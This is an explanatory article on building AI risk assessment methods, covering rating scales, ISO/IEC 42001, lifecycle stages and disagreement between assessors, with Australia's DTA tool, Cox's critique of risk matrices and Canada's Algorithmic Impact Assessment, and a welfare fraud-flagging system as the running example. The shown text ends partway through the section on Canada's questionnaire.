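# Designing an AI risk assessment method: scales for likelihood and severity, lifecycle coverage, and agreement between assessors

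## What an AI risk assessment method has to specify

An AI risk assessment is a judgment of what harm an AI system could cause, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Developers, companies and government agencies make these judgments before they release or buy a system, and some repeat them while the system is in use. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement of aims for AI safety research, gives two uses for the results: ranking risks and checking whether a risk has crossed a threshold that demands action. It also calls for more precise and repeatable measurement, partly because uncertain estimates force developers to keep large safety margins.

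An AI risk assessment method is the written procedure behind such a judgment. CSIRO's *RAI Risk Assessment*, a guidance page on responsible AI from Australia's national science agency, lists two weaknesses of current practice. Organisations often assess a system only once, and their ratings can rest on subjective judgment, particularly for principles that are hard to quantify, such as fairness.

To illustrate the parts of a method, suppose that a government agency that pays welfare benefits buys software to flag claims for fraud checks. The software handles 2 million claims a year. A flag can stop a payment, and some people whose payments stop will have done nothing wrong.

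### The parts of a method

An AI risk assessment method has to specify the object of assessment, the harm scenarios, the rating scales, a rule for combining ratings, acceptance limits, review triggers and records, so that other people can check and repeat an assessment. If an analyst only says that a piece of software is "medium" risk, a colleague has no way to check that answer, and the analyst may not be able to reconstruct it a year later.

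The method has to specify whether it assesses only the model that scores claims, or also the rule that stops payments and the staff who review the flags, because this choice changes the result. A model that wrongly flags one claim in a hundred makes 20,000 such errors a year. These do limited harm if a caseworker looks at each flag before any money stops, but a great deal if payments stop automatically.

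A harm scenario is a short chain of events that ends in harm to someone. For example, the software flags a valid claim because the claimant has moved house twice, the payment stops, and the claimant waits six weeks for a decision and falls behind on rent. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2012 for federal information systems, recommends scenarios over lists of separate weaknesses. Some weaknesses do damage only in combination, and a scenario is easier to explain to the people who have to decide.

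Scales list the permitted answers for likelihood and severity. A likelihood scale also needs a period or a number of uses, and NIST suggests the next six months, the next year or the time until a stated milestone. The guide splits likelihood into the chance that an event begins and the chance that it then does harm. If the software wrongly flags one claim in a hundred, and one in a hundred of those flags gets past the caseworkers and stops a payment, then one claim in 10,000 ends in a wrongful stop. That is rare for a single claimant, but the agency would see about 200 cases a year and should treat the event as close to certain. Two careful assessors could therefore choose opposite ends of the scale unless the method specifies whether to rate likelihood per claim or per year.

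The combination rule turns several judgments into one rating. It may be a risk matrix, which is a table with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, or a sum, a product or a weighted score. The choice of rule can change the rating. If both scales run from 1 to 5 and a scenario scores 2 for likelihood and 5 for severity, multiplying the scores gives 10 out of a possible 25, somewhat below the middle of the range. Taking the higher score gives 5, the top rating. The risk model in the NIST guide lists the factors to assess but doesn't specify an algorithm for combining them.

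Acceptance limits define which ratings the organisation will tolerate and who may approve an exception. Setting them in advance helps, because a team that has spent a year on a system has an incentive to judge its rating acceptable. The scales, the combination rule and the acceptance limits make up the risk criteria.

Review triggers are the dates, changes and events that require a new assessment. For the benefits software, they might include an annual date, any retraining of the model and any court ruling against the agency. Records preserve the evidence, the ratings and the reasons. According to NIST, an organisation can make its assessments more consistent between experts and over time by making its risk model explicit and requiring a written rationale for each value. That seems plausible, but only a trial with real assessors can show how large the gain is. NIST also warns that risk assessments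 "are often not precise instruments of measurement".

### Basic terms

Applied to the benefits software, the basic terms have these meanings:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | How probable a stated harm is over a stated period or number of uses | One claim in 10,000 ends in a wrongly stopped payment |
| Severity | How bad the harm would be if it happened | A claimant has no income for six weeks and falls behind on rent |
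| Ordinal scale | Ranked levels with no fixed distance between them | "Major" is worse than "moderate", by no stated amount |
| Inherent risk | Risk before the agency adds new safeguards | Every flag stops a payment automatically |
| Residual risk | Risk that remains after safeguards | Caseworkers check every flag first and still miss some errors |
| Repeatability | The same assessor, given the same evidence again, reaches the same result | An analyst rates the software "high" in March and, from the same file, "high" in June |
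| Reproducibility | Different assessors, given the same method and evidence, reach the same result | Two analysts in separate offices both choose "high" |
| Validity | The result matches the risk that actually exists | The analysts expect about 200 wrongful stops a year, and a later audit finds about 200 |

Ordinal scales are convenient, but they give only the order of the levels, not the distance between them. Multiplying a likelihood rank by a severity rank therefore assumes, without support, that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5. The levels often lack a basis too. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveyed 210 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, and found that only 36 distinguish levels of severity. Only 14 of those give a principled justification for the levels, such as earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy.

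A single severity level also doesn't show how uncertain an assessor is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, participants instead spread 100 percentage points across five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for harm over the next five years. This lets an expert record that a risk is probably minor but possibly catastrophic.

The line between inherent and residual risk depends on which safeguards already exist. If caseworkers have always checked flags, the inherent rating should account for those checks. If the agency introduces the checks in response to the assessment, they should count only toward the residual rating. Assessors who have not settled this will disagree about the ratings. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) avoids this disagreement by using a fixed starting point. In BenchRisk,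 its method for scoring the ways AI benchmarks can fail, every failure starts with a likelihood of 1.0, the worst case, and safeguards can lower it.

Repeatability has more than one meaning. For NIST, it is the ability to repeat an assessment in the future in a way that allows comparison with earlier ones, so that an organisation can see trends. The evidence may have changed between assessments. ASTM, an American standards body, defines it more narrowly. According to the summary in SimTK's *Glossary and Definitions/reproducibility*, repeatability involves the same operator repeating the work on the same equipment within a short time, whereas reproducibility involves different operators, equipment or laboratories. The narrower meaning is better for testing a method, because if the rating changes while the evidence stays the same, the fault lies with the assessor or the method.

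Neither property implies validity. Two analysts may both rate the software as low risk because the procedure manual describes a caseworker check on every flag. If caseworkers approve flags in bulk without reading them, both ratings are wrong even though they agree.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The main international standard on managing AI is ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote it for organisations of any size that provide or use AI systems. National bodies have since adopted it, including the Bureau of Indian Standards, whose *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is identical to the original.

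Clause 6.1.2 requires an organisation to identify the risks that help or hinder its AI objectives and assess their potential consequences for itself, individuals and societies. It must also assess their "realistic likelihood", though only "where applicable", and determine a level for each risk. It must then compare those levels with its risk criteria and decide which risks to treat first. The organisation must design the process so that repeated assessments can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results".

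That last phrase is the closest the standard comes to a test of quality, but it is loose. Clause 3 defines 26 terms but none of the three adjectives. On a natural reading, "consistent" covers repeatability and reproducibility, and "comparable" means that the agency can compare this year's rating with last year's, or one system's rating with another's. The process also only has to be capable of producing such results. Neither clause 6.1.2 nor clause 8.2 requires an organisation to give two assessors the same file and see whether they agree.

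ISO/IEC 42001 prescribes no scale or formula. Each organisation chooses the number of levels, their wording and how they combine, but clause 6.1.1 requires it to set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. A note to that clause also lets the organisation adopt a definition of risk suited to its sector. According to its introduction, the standard "avoids specific guidance on management processes". A standard meant for hospitals, banks and small software firms could hardly do otherwise. As a result, two agencies could run the same benefits software and both conform to the standard, yet one could rate the software "low" and the other "unacceptable".

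Clause 8.2 requires organisations to carry out risk assessments at planned intervals, or when significant changes are proposed or occur, and to keep records of all the results. Each organisation again decides how long the interval is and what counts as "significant", so a method needs explicit review triggers. Under clause 6.1.3, designated managers must approve the residual risks. The standard is voluntary, but the EU AI Act makes reassessment a legal duty for high-risk systems.

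### Risk assessment and impact assessment

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an AI system impact assessment as well as a risk assessment. The risk assessment starts from the organisation's objectives, so the agency would list undetected fraud, legal costs and damage to its reputation alongside hardship for claimants. The impact assessment, under clause 6.1.4, covers only the consequences for individuals, groups and societies, from foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The agency must then consider the impact assessment's findings in the risk assessment. Otherwise it could rate a wrongly stopped payment as trivial, because the error costs the agency almost nothing.

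ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), gives guidance on the impact assessment. It covers timing, responsibilities, thresholds for sensitive uses, impact scales, approval and review. Its annexes explain how to use it with ISO/IEC 42001 and with ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk management. The law firm CMS notes in its *ISO/IEC 42005:2025* that the impact assessment should evaluate both the magnitude and the likelihood of each impact. The risk assessment and the impact assessment therefore both consider likelihood and severity, and they differ mainly in whose losses they cover.

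CMS also lists the changes that call for a new impact assessment: a new intended use, different users, new customer expectations, a different operating environment, or new laws and policies. This list is more concrete than anything in ISO/IEC 42001, whose wording on triggers leaves a small gap. Clause 8.2, on risk assessments, applies when significant changes "are proposed or occur", while clause 8.4, on impact assessments, applies when changes "are proposed to occur". If a recession brought the agency a new kind of claimant, nobody would have proposed that change, so the standard, read literally, would require a new risk assessment but let the impact assessment wait until its next planned date. An agency can close the gap by using one list of triggers for both assessments.

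### The stages of the lifecycle

An AI system's lifecycle runs from conception to retirement. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), the vocabulary standard with the number 22989, divides it into eight stages. For the benefits software they might look like this:

1. Inception: the agency decides why it wants the software and which claims it will cover.
2. Design and development: a team gathers past claims and trains the model.
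3. Verification and validation: testers run the model on claims whose true outcome they know.
4. Deployment: the agency connects the software to its payment system and trains caseworkers.
5. Operation and monitoring: the software processes live claims, and staff count errors and complaints.
6. Continuous validation: staff keep testing the running system, above all if it goes on learning from new claims.
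7. Re-evaluation: the agency reconsiders whether the software still meets its goals at an acceptable risk.
8. Retirement: the agency switches the software off and deals with the stored data and any open flags.

Data collection is not a separate stage here, although the choice of past claims may determine which groups the model flags too often. An organisation that wants to assess risk during data collection can add a stage for it, because ISO/IEC 42001 allows organisations to specify their own stages.

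The stage matters to an assessor mainly because the evidence changes. At inception nobody has measured an error rate, so the assessor can base a likelihood rating only on experience with similar systems. At the third stage, testers can estimate the error rate, though from old claims and under test conditions. After a year of operation, the agency can count wrongful stops directly if it investigates them. A competent assessor may therefore give the same scenario three different ratings without making a mistake. NIST likewise states that the validity of any risk assessment "is bounded in time".

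### Why assessors disagree

Assessors can also reach different ratings at the same stage and from the same file. One cause is that they imagine different scenarios. If a payment is wrongly stopped, for example, one assessor may picture a two-day delay and another an eviction. Each may choose the right severity level for the case they have in mind. They need a written scenario that states how long the payment stops and for whom, since better wording on the scale would not help them.

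Assessors may also read the scale differently. Two assessors may both have the six-week stop in mind, but one takes "major" to mean permanent injury and the other any serious loss of income. Descriptions of each level, with worked examples, address this problem.

The hardest cause of disagreement to remove is that assessors weigh the evidence differently. If the supplier's tests show very few errors but newspapers report many wrongful stops from similar software abroad, one analyst may trust the tests and another the reports. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary American guide, lists several kinds of evidence for likelihood and magnitude, including past uses in similar contexts, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders, but does not rank them. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* points out that risk assessors assign a score from the available evidence,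 their own judgment and professional experience, rather than from a likelihood function in the statistical sense.

If a method told assessors which evidence to prioritize, their ratings would probably converge, but bad priorities would make them converge on the wrong answer. Some disagreement about evidence is therefore worth recording. Researchers can find out how far assessors differ by giving several people the same rubric, as *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) did with eight raters, and calculating an agreement statistic, which measures how closely their results match. Researchers also have to read the written reasons to learn whether the raters imagined different events, interpreted the levels differently or trusted different evidence, since the statistic doesn't show this.

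## Australia's government tool and the five-by-five risk matrix

Australia's federal government has an AI impact assessment tool with most of the parts described above, including ordinal scales, a risk matrix, a combination rule and review triggers. The tool is from the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which oversees the government's use of technology. An updated government policy of 1 December 2025 requires impact assessments for many uses of AI, and agencies have until 15 December 2026 to comply.

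Despite its name, the tool begins with a risk assessment. It covers both harm to the public and damage to the government's reputation, combining the two perspectives that ISO/IEC 42001 keeps separate.

### How an assessment proceeds

An agency first checks whether its use of AI falls within the policy. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) lists five criteria, and meeting any one of them is enough. The benefits software from the previous section meets at least three: its failure could cause more than insignificant harm, it would materially influence administrative decisions about people, and it uses personal data.

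An assessing officer then describes the system, its purpose, the people it affects and any alternatives that don't use AI. After that, the officer rates eight risks:

1. reduced access to government services, or less inclusive services
2. unfair discrimination
3. stereotyping or demeaning portrayals of people
4. harm to people, businesses or the environment
5. loss of privacy
6. security problems that come from the sensitivity of the data
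7. security problems that come from the AI system or its supplier
8. damage to the government's reputation or to public confidence in it

For each risk, the officer chooses a likelihood level and a level of "consequence", the DTA's term for severity. The officer then looks up the rating in a matrix and explains it and its assumptions in writing. If all eight ratings are low, a second official, the approving officer, can end the assessment there. If any rating is medium or high, the agency must abandon the project, change what the system does until every rating is low, or complete a longer assessment of matters such as fairness, reliability and legal accountability.

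The eight ratings therefore mainly determine how much further scrutiny a system gets. The longer assessment considers which safeguards the system needs.

After approval, the agency must monitor the system and formally revalidate the assessment if the system's scope, use or operation changes materially. It may also set its own dates and triggers for revalidation. For example, if staff started using the benefits software to set the size of payments, the agency would have to revalidate the assessment. It is less clear whether it would have to do so if a recession changed the mix of claimants, since the software and its use would stay the same.

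### The likelihood scale and the matrix

The final tool's likelihood scale and matrix are in a Word form that officers fill in. The DTA also published a scale and matrix in 2024 for a pilot version. The worked examples here use the pilot's, which may differ in detail from the final ones.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence rating advice* gave these likelihood levels for the pilot:

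| Level | Probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 91% and above | Almost certain to happen in the foreseeable future |
| Likely | 61–90% | Will probably happen in the foreseeable future |
| Possible | 31–60% | May happen in the foreseeable future |
| Unlikely | 5–30% | May happen at some time, but probably not in the foreseeable future |
| Rare | Less than 5% | Would take exceptional circumstances or an unusual combination of events |

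The percentages help, but "foreseeable future" has no defined length. One officer may think of the next budget year, and another of the ten years the agency expects to run the software. If a harm has a 10% chance of happening in any one year, the first officer would rate it "unlikely". The second would rate it "likely", because its chance over ten years is about 65% if the years are independent.

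The matrix, from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment*, combines the two levels:

| Likelihood | Insignificant | Minor | Moderate | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Likely | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Possible | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
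| Rare | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

Six of the 25 cells are low risk, 11 are medium and eight are high, and the 19 medium and high cells lead to the longer assessment. The matrix also gives more weight to severity than to likelihood. It rates an unlikely but severe harm as high, but an almost certain but minor one as only medium. This weighting is defensible, but it is a value judgment, and an officer can look up a cell without noticing it.

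### Rating the benefits software

Suppose that the benefits agency rates its software before it adds any safeguards, so that all 20,000 wrongful flags a year stop a payment. A plausible set of ratings, with invented scenarios, would be:

| Risk | Scenario | Likelihood | Severity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | People whose payments stop can't get through to the agency | Likely | Moderate | Medium |
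| Discrimination | The model flags people who move often, many of them renters or people leaving violent homes | Likely | Major | High |
| Stereotyping | Staff come to associate certain suburbs with fraud | Unlikely | Minor | Low |
| Harm | Thousands of claimants lose income and fall behind on rent | Almost certain | Major | High |
| Privacy | The supplier misuses income and address records | Unlikely | Major | Medium |
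| Data security | An outsider copies the claims database | Unlikely | Major | Medium |
| System security | Fraudsters work out how to avoid a flag | Possible | Moderate | Medium |
| Reputation | Newspapers report the wrongful stops | Likely | Major | High |

The overall rating is high, and only large changes to several rows would alter it. The method is less stable when the harm is smaller. Suppose caseworkers have always checked flags, so their checks count toward inherent risk, and only 200 wrongful stops a year get through. An officer who considers the individual claim sees a chance of one in 10,000, chooses "rare" and "moderate", and gets a low rating for harm. An officer who considers the whole year chooses "almost certain", and gets a medium rating if they consider 200 stopped payments a "minor" harm, or a high rating if they consider them "moderate". All three ratings rest on the same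 facts, and none clearly breaks the pilot's instructions.

### The wording of the severity levels

The choice between "minor" and "moderate" depends on descriptions in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table*, which has an entry for each of the eight risks at each of the five levels. For harm to people, minor covers isolated incidents "mildly affecting the public", moderate covers "noticeable negative effects on the public", and major covers "significant public harm causing distress and potentially lasting damage". Two hundred households without income for six weeks could fit any of these. The cases are isolated among 2 million claims, the effects are noticeable, and an eviction could do lasting damage.

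Other entries are vague about numbers. Access problems rate as moderate if an agency makes "many compromises" and a "modest number of users" have considerable difficulty. Fifty people might be a modest number for a national benefits agency but nearly all the users of a small grants programme. The entry for severe access problems is easier to apply because it refers to a majority of users, which an agency can count.

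Some descriptions are nearly circular. Discrimination is moderate when there are "moderate levels of discrimination", and major when it causes "major, tangible harm". The first description is little help to an officer who doesn't already know what the DTA means by "moderate".

The table is also hard to apply because each entry combines several measures, such as the number of people affected, how serious the harm is, how easily the agency can reverse it and how the public reacts. These often rise together, but a wrongful stop that led to one claimant's death would be irreversible, yet it would affect only one person and might never reach the newspapers. The table has no rule for such a case. The DTA describes its examples as illustrative, so officers can use their own judgment and may rate the same case differently.

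The entries also blur two distinctions that the method depends on. One is between likelihood and severity. The severe level for privacy includes "significant potential to expose sensitive information of a vast number of individuals". Potential is a matter of likelihood, so an officer who has already rated likelihood on its own scale could count it twice.

The severity scale also mixes inherent and residual risk. Many of the lower levels describe a problem that staff find and fix quickly. For example, discrimination is rated insignificant if the agency identifies and deals with it before it causes harm. An officer can only choose that level by assuming that the agency has a good system for detecting discrimination. If that system is new, the officer should leave it out of an inherent rating, but the scale's wording encourages counting it.

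### The highest rating wins

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment* uses the highest of its eight ratings as the overall rating. Officers who are uncertain or disagree about a rating must choose the higher one.

The highest-rating rule has a clear advantage over an average, which can hide a serious risk. If the benefits software were rated high for harm to people and low for the other seven risks, an average would come out close to low, even though good data security doesn't make up for 20,000 stopped payments. The rule does lose information, since a system with one high rating gets the same overall result as a system with eight. The Australian Capital Territory government's *AI Assurance Self Assessment Template Draft* keeps some of that information by recording the highest risk together with the number of risks rated medium or higher.

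The rule also affects agreement between assessors, and the effect depends on the system. Suppose every risk of a system is truly low, but each assessor mistakenly chooses medium on any one question 10% of the time, independently of the other questions and of other assessors. Two assessors will then agree on a single question 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). But each assessor has only a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of rating all eight questions low, so the chance that they agree on whether the system passes the gate is only 51% (0.43² + 0.57²).

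For a dangerous system, however, assessors agree more often on the overall rating than on the individual risks. Suppose three of the risks are serious and each assessor rates each of them high 80% of the time. The two assessors agree on any one of these risks 68% of the time, but each has a 99% chance of rating at least one of them high, so they agree on the overall rating about 98% of the time.

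The true effects are probably smaller, because real assessors' errors are not independent. A cautious officer will tend to be cautious throughout the assessment. Still, if a study reported agreement only on the overall rating, the same method could look excellent or poor depending on which systems the study included.

The instruction to choose the higher rating when people disagree is cautious, and probably sensible for a gate. Stopping a harmless system creates some extra paperwork, whereas a harmful system that passes may get no further review before launch. Canada's questionnaire for automated decisions takes the opposite approach to unknown answers.

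The instruction is a flawed way to make ratings consistent, though, because the result depends on how many people the officer consults. If each person has an independent 20% chance of thinking that a risk is high, an officer working alone will choose high 20% of the time. A group of five that follows the rule will choose high 67% of the time, because only one member has to think the risk is high. The DTA recommends consulting experts but does not require it, so two agencies could rate similar systems differently because one consulted more people. Readers of the final rating also can't see the disagreement unless someone records the original views.

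### What the pilot found

The DTA piloted its draft tool with 21 volunteer agencies from September to November 2024. One of the pilot's nine risk questions asked about AI that influences decisions affecting people, businesses or the environment, but the final tool doesn't list this as a separate risk. The final tool still covers some of this risk for the benefits software, because a wrongly stopped payment counts as harm to people. Influence over administrative decisions is also one of the criteria that bring a system within the policy.

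Agencies reported 43 assessments. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale*, 22 were for simple, low-risk uses and ended at the first stage, 14 went further, and the agencies did not specify the type of the other seven. Only two uses were rated high. None of the 14 longer assessments was finished when the pilot ended. Most of the systems were still at an early, exploratory stage, and none changed enough to require a reassessment, so the pilot provides no evidence on the review triggers.

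Sixteen agencies returned 23 survey responses. In about 70% of the responses, agencies described the questions as clear, and in close to two-thirds they said the process had helped identify risks that existing procedures would have missed. But when asked which sections were particularly challenging, agencies named the risk assessment in 43% of responses, or about ten. That section also drew more comments and suggestions than any other, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations*.

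These results are compatible, because an officer can find a question clear and still struggle to answer it, and two officers can both find a question clear but understand it differently. People with a background in risk management or data governance generally followed the reasoning behind the risk questions, while those with less experience found them harder to interpret and apply.

The DTA attributes part of the difficulty to the pilot's instruction that officers rate each risk after accounting for mitigations. The accompanying guidance, also called *Threshold assessment*, counted safeguards that the agency had planned but not yet built. Officers therefore had to judge both the danger and how well the safeguards would work, which in the DTA's view made subjective or inconsistent ratings more likely.

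In the benefits software example, two officers may agree that the model makes 20,000 errors a year but disagree about how many caseworkers will catch. If one officer expects them to catch 99%, 200 wrongful stops remain. If the other has seen busy caseworkers approve flags in bulk and expects them to catch half, 10,000 remain. Before launch, neither officer has data on the caseworkers' performance, so their estimates depend on how much they trust the planned review.

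Rating risks after safeguards also gave teams an incentive to improve their risk controls, because in the pilot a team with a medium rating could avoid the longer assessment by bringing every rating down to low. Good controls should lower a rating, but this also let a team rely on an untested safeguard to avoid the review that would have examined it.

In the final tool, officers instead rate inherent risk, with only existing, standard controls in place. To get a low rating, a team may now change the system's scope and function, but not its risk controls. These changes improve the tool. Officers have one fewer thing to estimate, although they must still agree on which controls are standard.

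However, the final severity descriptions for the eight remaining risks are almost identical to the pilot's, even though the DTA had said that more objective criteria would be a focus of its next updates. Officers who interpreted "moderate" differently from one another in 2024 could therefore still do so.

The pilot did not measure agreement between assessors. The DTA studied what officers thought of the process, not the content of their assessments, and its results include no comparison of two officers rating the same system. The sample would also have been a poor test of agreement, because two officers who each rated nine in ten systems low risk at random would agree 82% of the time. The DTA also says agencies may have rated some uses low because staff knew too little about the risks of AI, in which case higher agreement could have reflected a shared mistake.

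### Cox's critique of risk matrices

Clearer wording would not fix problems with the matrix itself. The best-known account of these problems is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) by Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst. Cox defined quantitative risk as probability multiplied by consequence, and asked how accurately a matrix can rank risks by that measure.

He found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason is that a matrix gives the same rating to risks of very different sizes. It can also rate the smaller of two risks higher, because the boundaries between its cells are straight while risks of equal size lie on a curve. For example, a 10% chance of harming 100 people, a 50% chance of harming 20 and a certainty of harming ten all have an expected harm of ten people. The curve through these points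 cuts across cells wherever the designer draws the boundaries, so some cells contain risks with expected harms both above and below ten people.

The pilot matrix produces such errors. Calculating them requires numerical severity levels, which the DTA does not supply. Suppose that the harm is the same for everyone affected, and that "insignificant" means one person is affected, "minor" 2 to 10, "moderate" 11 to 100, "major" 101 to 1,000 and "severe" more than 1,000. The likelihood bands come from the pilot.

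| | Likelihood | Severity | People harmed on average | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 31% (possible) | 101 people (major) | 31 | High |
| Risk B | 90% (likely) | 100 people (moderate) | 90 | Medium |

Risk B is nearly three times as large as risk A but gets the lower rating. The two risks would harm almost the same number of people if they occurred, but one additional person puts risk A in the "major" category, and this outweighs risk B's much greater likelihood.

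Much larger errors are possible because the top severity level has no upper limit. Suppose there is a 4% chance that a faulty update to the benefits software will wrongly stop 200,000 payments. The expected harm is 8,000 people, but the rating is medium because the event is rare and severe. A 91% chance of wrongly stopping 11 payments has an expected harm of about ten people and a high rating. Someone who gives disasters more weight than their expected harm would find this result even harder to accept.

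Cox claims that a matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning that it does worse than a random choice. This can happen when frequent harms tend to be mild and severe harms tend to be rare, as is common in practice. One of his examples uses a two-by-two matrix with both scales running from 0 to 1 and divided at 0.5. A risk is low if both values are below 0.5, and medium if just one is above. Suppose that every risk has a probability equal to 0.75 minus its consequence. A risk with a consequence of 0.3 then has a probability of 0.45, so it is rated low, and its size (probability times consequence) is 0.135. A risk with a consequence of 0.1 has a probability of 0.65, so it is rated medium, but its size is only 0.065. Apart from ties at the boundaries, every low risk in this example is larger than every medium risk, so a manager who dealt with the medium risks first would always choose the smaller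 ones.

Cox also set out conditions that a sound matrix should meet. The weakest is that every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom one. The pilot matrix meets this condition with the numbers assumed above. Its smallest high risk is a 91% chance of harming 11 people, or about ten on average, and its largest low risk is just under a 5% chance of harming 100, or about five. The matrix can still misorder risks in neighbouring categories, but it won't rate a smaller risk high and a larger one low. This result depends on the assumed numbers. If an agency set "moderate" at 11 to 1,000 people, its matrix would fail the test, because a rare, moderate harm could affect almost 50 people on average and still be rated low.

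### Replies to Cox

Cox advised organisations to use matrices with caution and to explain the judgments built into them. Later authors mostly accepted his mathematics but disagreed about how far good design can fix the problems he identified.

*Improving Risk Matrices* (Levine, 2012) argued for logarithmic scales, on which each level is a fixed multiple of the one below. Curves of equal risk then become straight diagonal lines, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If every level on both scales is ten times the last, and each diagonal of cells has its own rating, a risk can be at most ten times greater than one rated a step higher, and never greater than one rated two steps higher. The pilot's likelihood scale is far from logarithmic. It has four bands for probabilities of 5% and above and one for everything below, so a one-in-25 chance and a one-in-a-million chance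 are both "rare". The scale therefore barely distinguishes between the probabilities of the catastrophic but improbable failures that some AI systems could cause.

Nijs Jan Duijm reviewed the objections in *Recommendations on the Use and Design of Risk Matrices* (2015) and proposed ways to address them. One was to plot risks on continuous scales, so that two risks in the same region remain distinguishable. This removes the sudden jump between 100 and 101 people, but it requires assessors to supply numbers. An officer who can't tell "possible" from "likely" will not find it easier to choose between 45% and 65%.

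How much the errors matter also depends on the decision. If the benefits agency used the pilot matrix to decide which risk to spend money on first, the reversal of risks A and B could lead it to choose the wrong one. The reversal would matter little at the gate, because medium and high ratings both lead to the longer assessment, though a high overall rating brings additional requirements. The important boundary at the gate is between low and medium. On the assumed numbers, a 4% chance of harming 100 people passes the gate, with an expected harm of four people, while a 61% chance of harming one person does not, with an expected harm of 0.61 people. This mistake is small compared with the uncertainty in any estimate made before launch. Cox's critique is therefore a strong objection to using a matrix to set priorities and a weaker one to using it to decide which systems need a closer look.

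### How people use matrices and probability words

The mathematical critique assumes that assessors put each risk in the right cell. In *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices* (2013), David Ball and John Watt tested how people use matrices to rate hazards in public leisure activities, including travel. Different assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, and the ratings still varied widely after long reflection and learning. Ball and Watt attributed the differences to people's beliefs and worldviews, and to other psychological and social factors that assessments seldom acknowledge. AI systems are less familiar than leisure hazards, so assessors are unlikely to find them easier to rate.

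*How People Understand Risk Matrices, and How Matrix Design Can Improve Their Use* (Holly Sutherland and colleagues, 2022) compared several matrix designs with each other and with plain text, in two online experiments with 2,699 participants in total. Matrices were not always better than text. When each step on a scale was a multiple of the one before, labels that showed this helped people understand the matrix. But the participants were reading ratings that someone else had made, so the experiments don't show whether better labels would bring assessors' own ratings closer together.

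Assessors can also disagree because they interpret probability words differently. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent described a 1951 intelligence report that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. On the pilot's scale, that range would run from "unlikely" to "likely".

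Later research suggests that numbers help when placed beside the words. David Budescu and colleagues, in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014), studied how people in 24 countries understood the probability terms in reports on climate change. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the reports' official definitions. They came closer to the definitions when each term appeared with its numerical range in the sentence. This evidence supports the DTA's pilot scale, which put percentages next to its words, though officers would probably benefit most from seeing the percentages when they choose a level.

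Severity can also influence how people read likelihood words. In *Communicating Environmental Risks* (2011), Adam Harris and Adam Corner found that people assigned a higher probability to the same expression when it described a more severe outcome. A matrix treats likelihood and severity as separate judgments, but if an officer's idea of "possible" changes when the harm is an eviction instead of a short delay, severity affects the rating through both scales.

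New South Wales has tried to make risk ratings less subjective by leaving less to judgment. iTnews reported in *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* that the state had replaced its self-assessments with a spreadsheet that determines the level of oversight automatically. For example, public-facing chatbots that collect sensitive personal information are always rated high risk. The state's Office for AI expects an assessment to take less than 30 minutes, down from days. Two officers who enter the same facts should get the same answer, which the federal tool doesn't guarantee. However, an error in the rules will affect every agency that uses the spreadsheet, and disagreement between officers won't reveal it.

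## Canada's weighted questionnaire for automated decisions

Canada's federal government uses a points system that leaves less to an officer's overall judgment than the Australian tool does. Its Algorithmic Impact Assessment is an online questionnaire for software that makes or supports administrative decisions about people. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to complete it since April 2019. Officers answer questions about the system instead of choosing a likelihood level or looking up a rating in a risk matrix. The answers earn points, and the total determines which of four impact levels the system gets.

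### Points in place of likelihood

The current version has 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2026), the guidance page from the department in charge of the questionnaire, gives these maximum scores:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Public scrutiny, disadvantaged clients, risk of exploitation |
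| System | 9 | 17 | Who built the system and who answers for it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether staff can explain the outputs |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The type of decision, such as social assistance |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and income, and how long they last |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security classification, number of sources |
| **All risk areas** | **65** | **169** | |
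| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Who the department consulted |
| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 67 | Data quality, audit trails, appeals, privacy |
| **All mitigation areas** | **41** | **77** | |

None of the questions requires an estimate of how often the system will cause harm. The impact questions used to mention likelihood. In version 0.10.0, which was used for the published case below, officers rated what the impacts on people "will likely be". The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) replaced this with the impacts a decision "could have". An officer who follows the new wording closely will rate a possible impact even if it is improbable.

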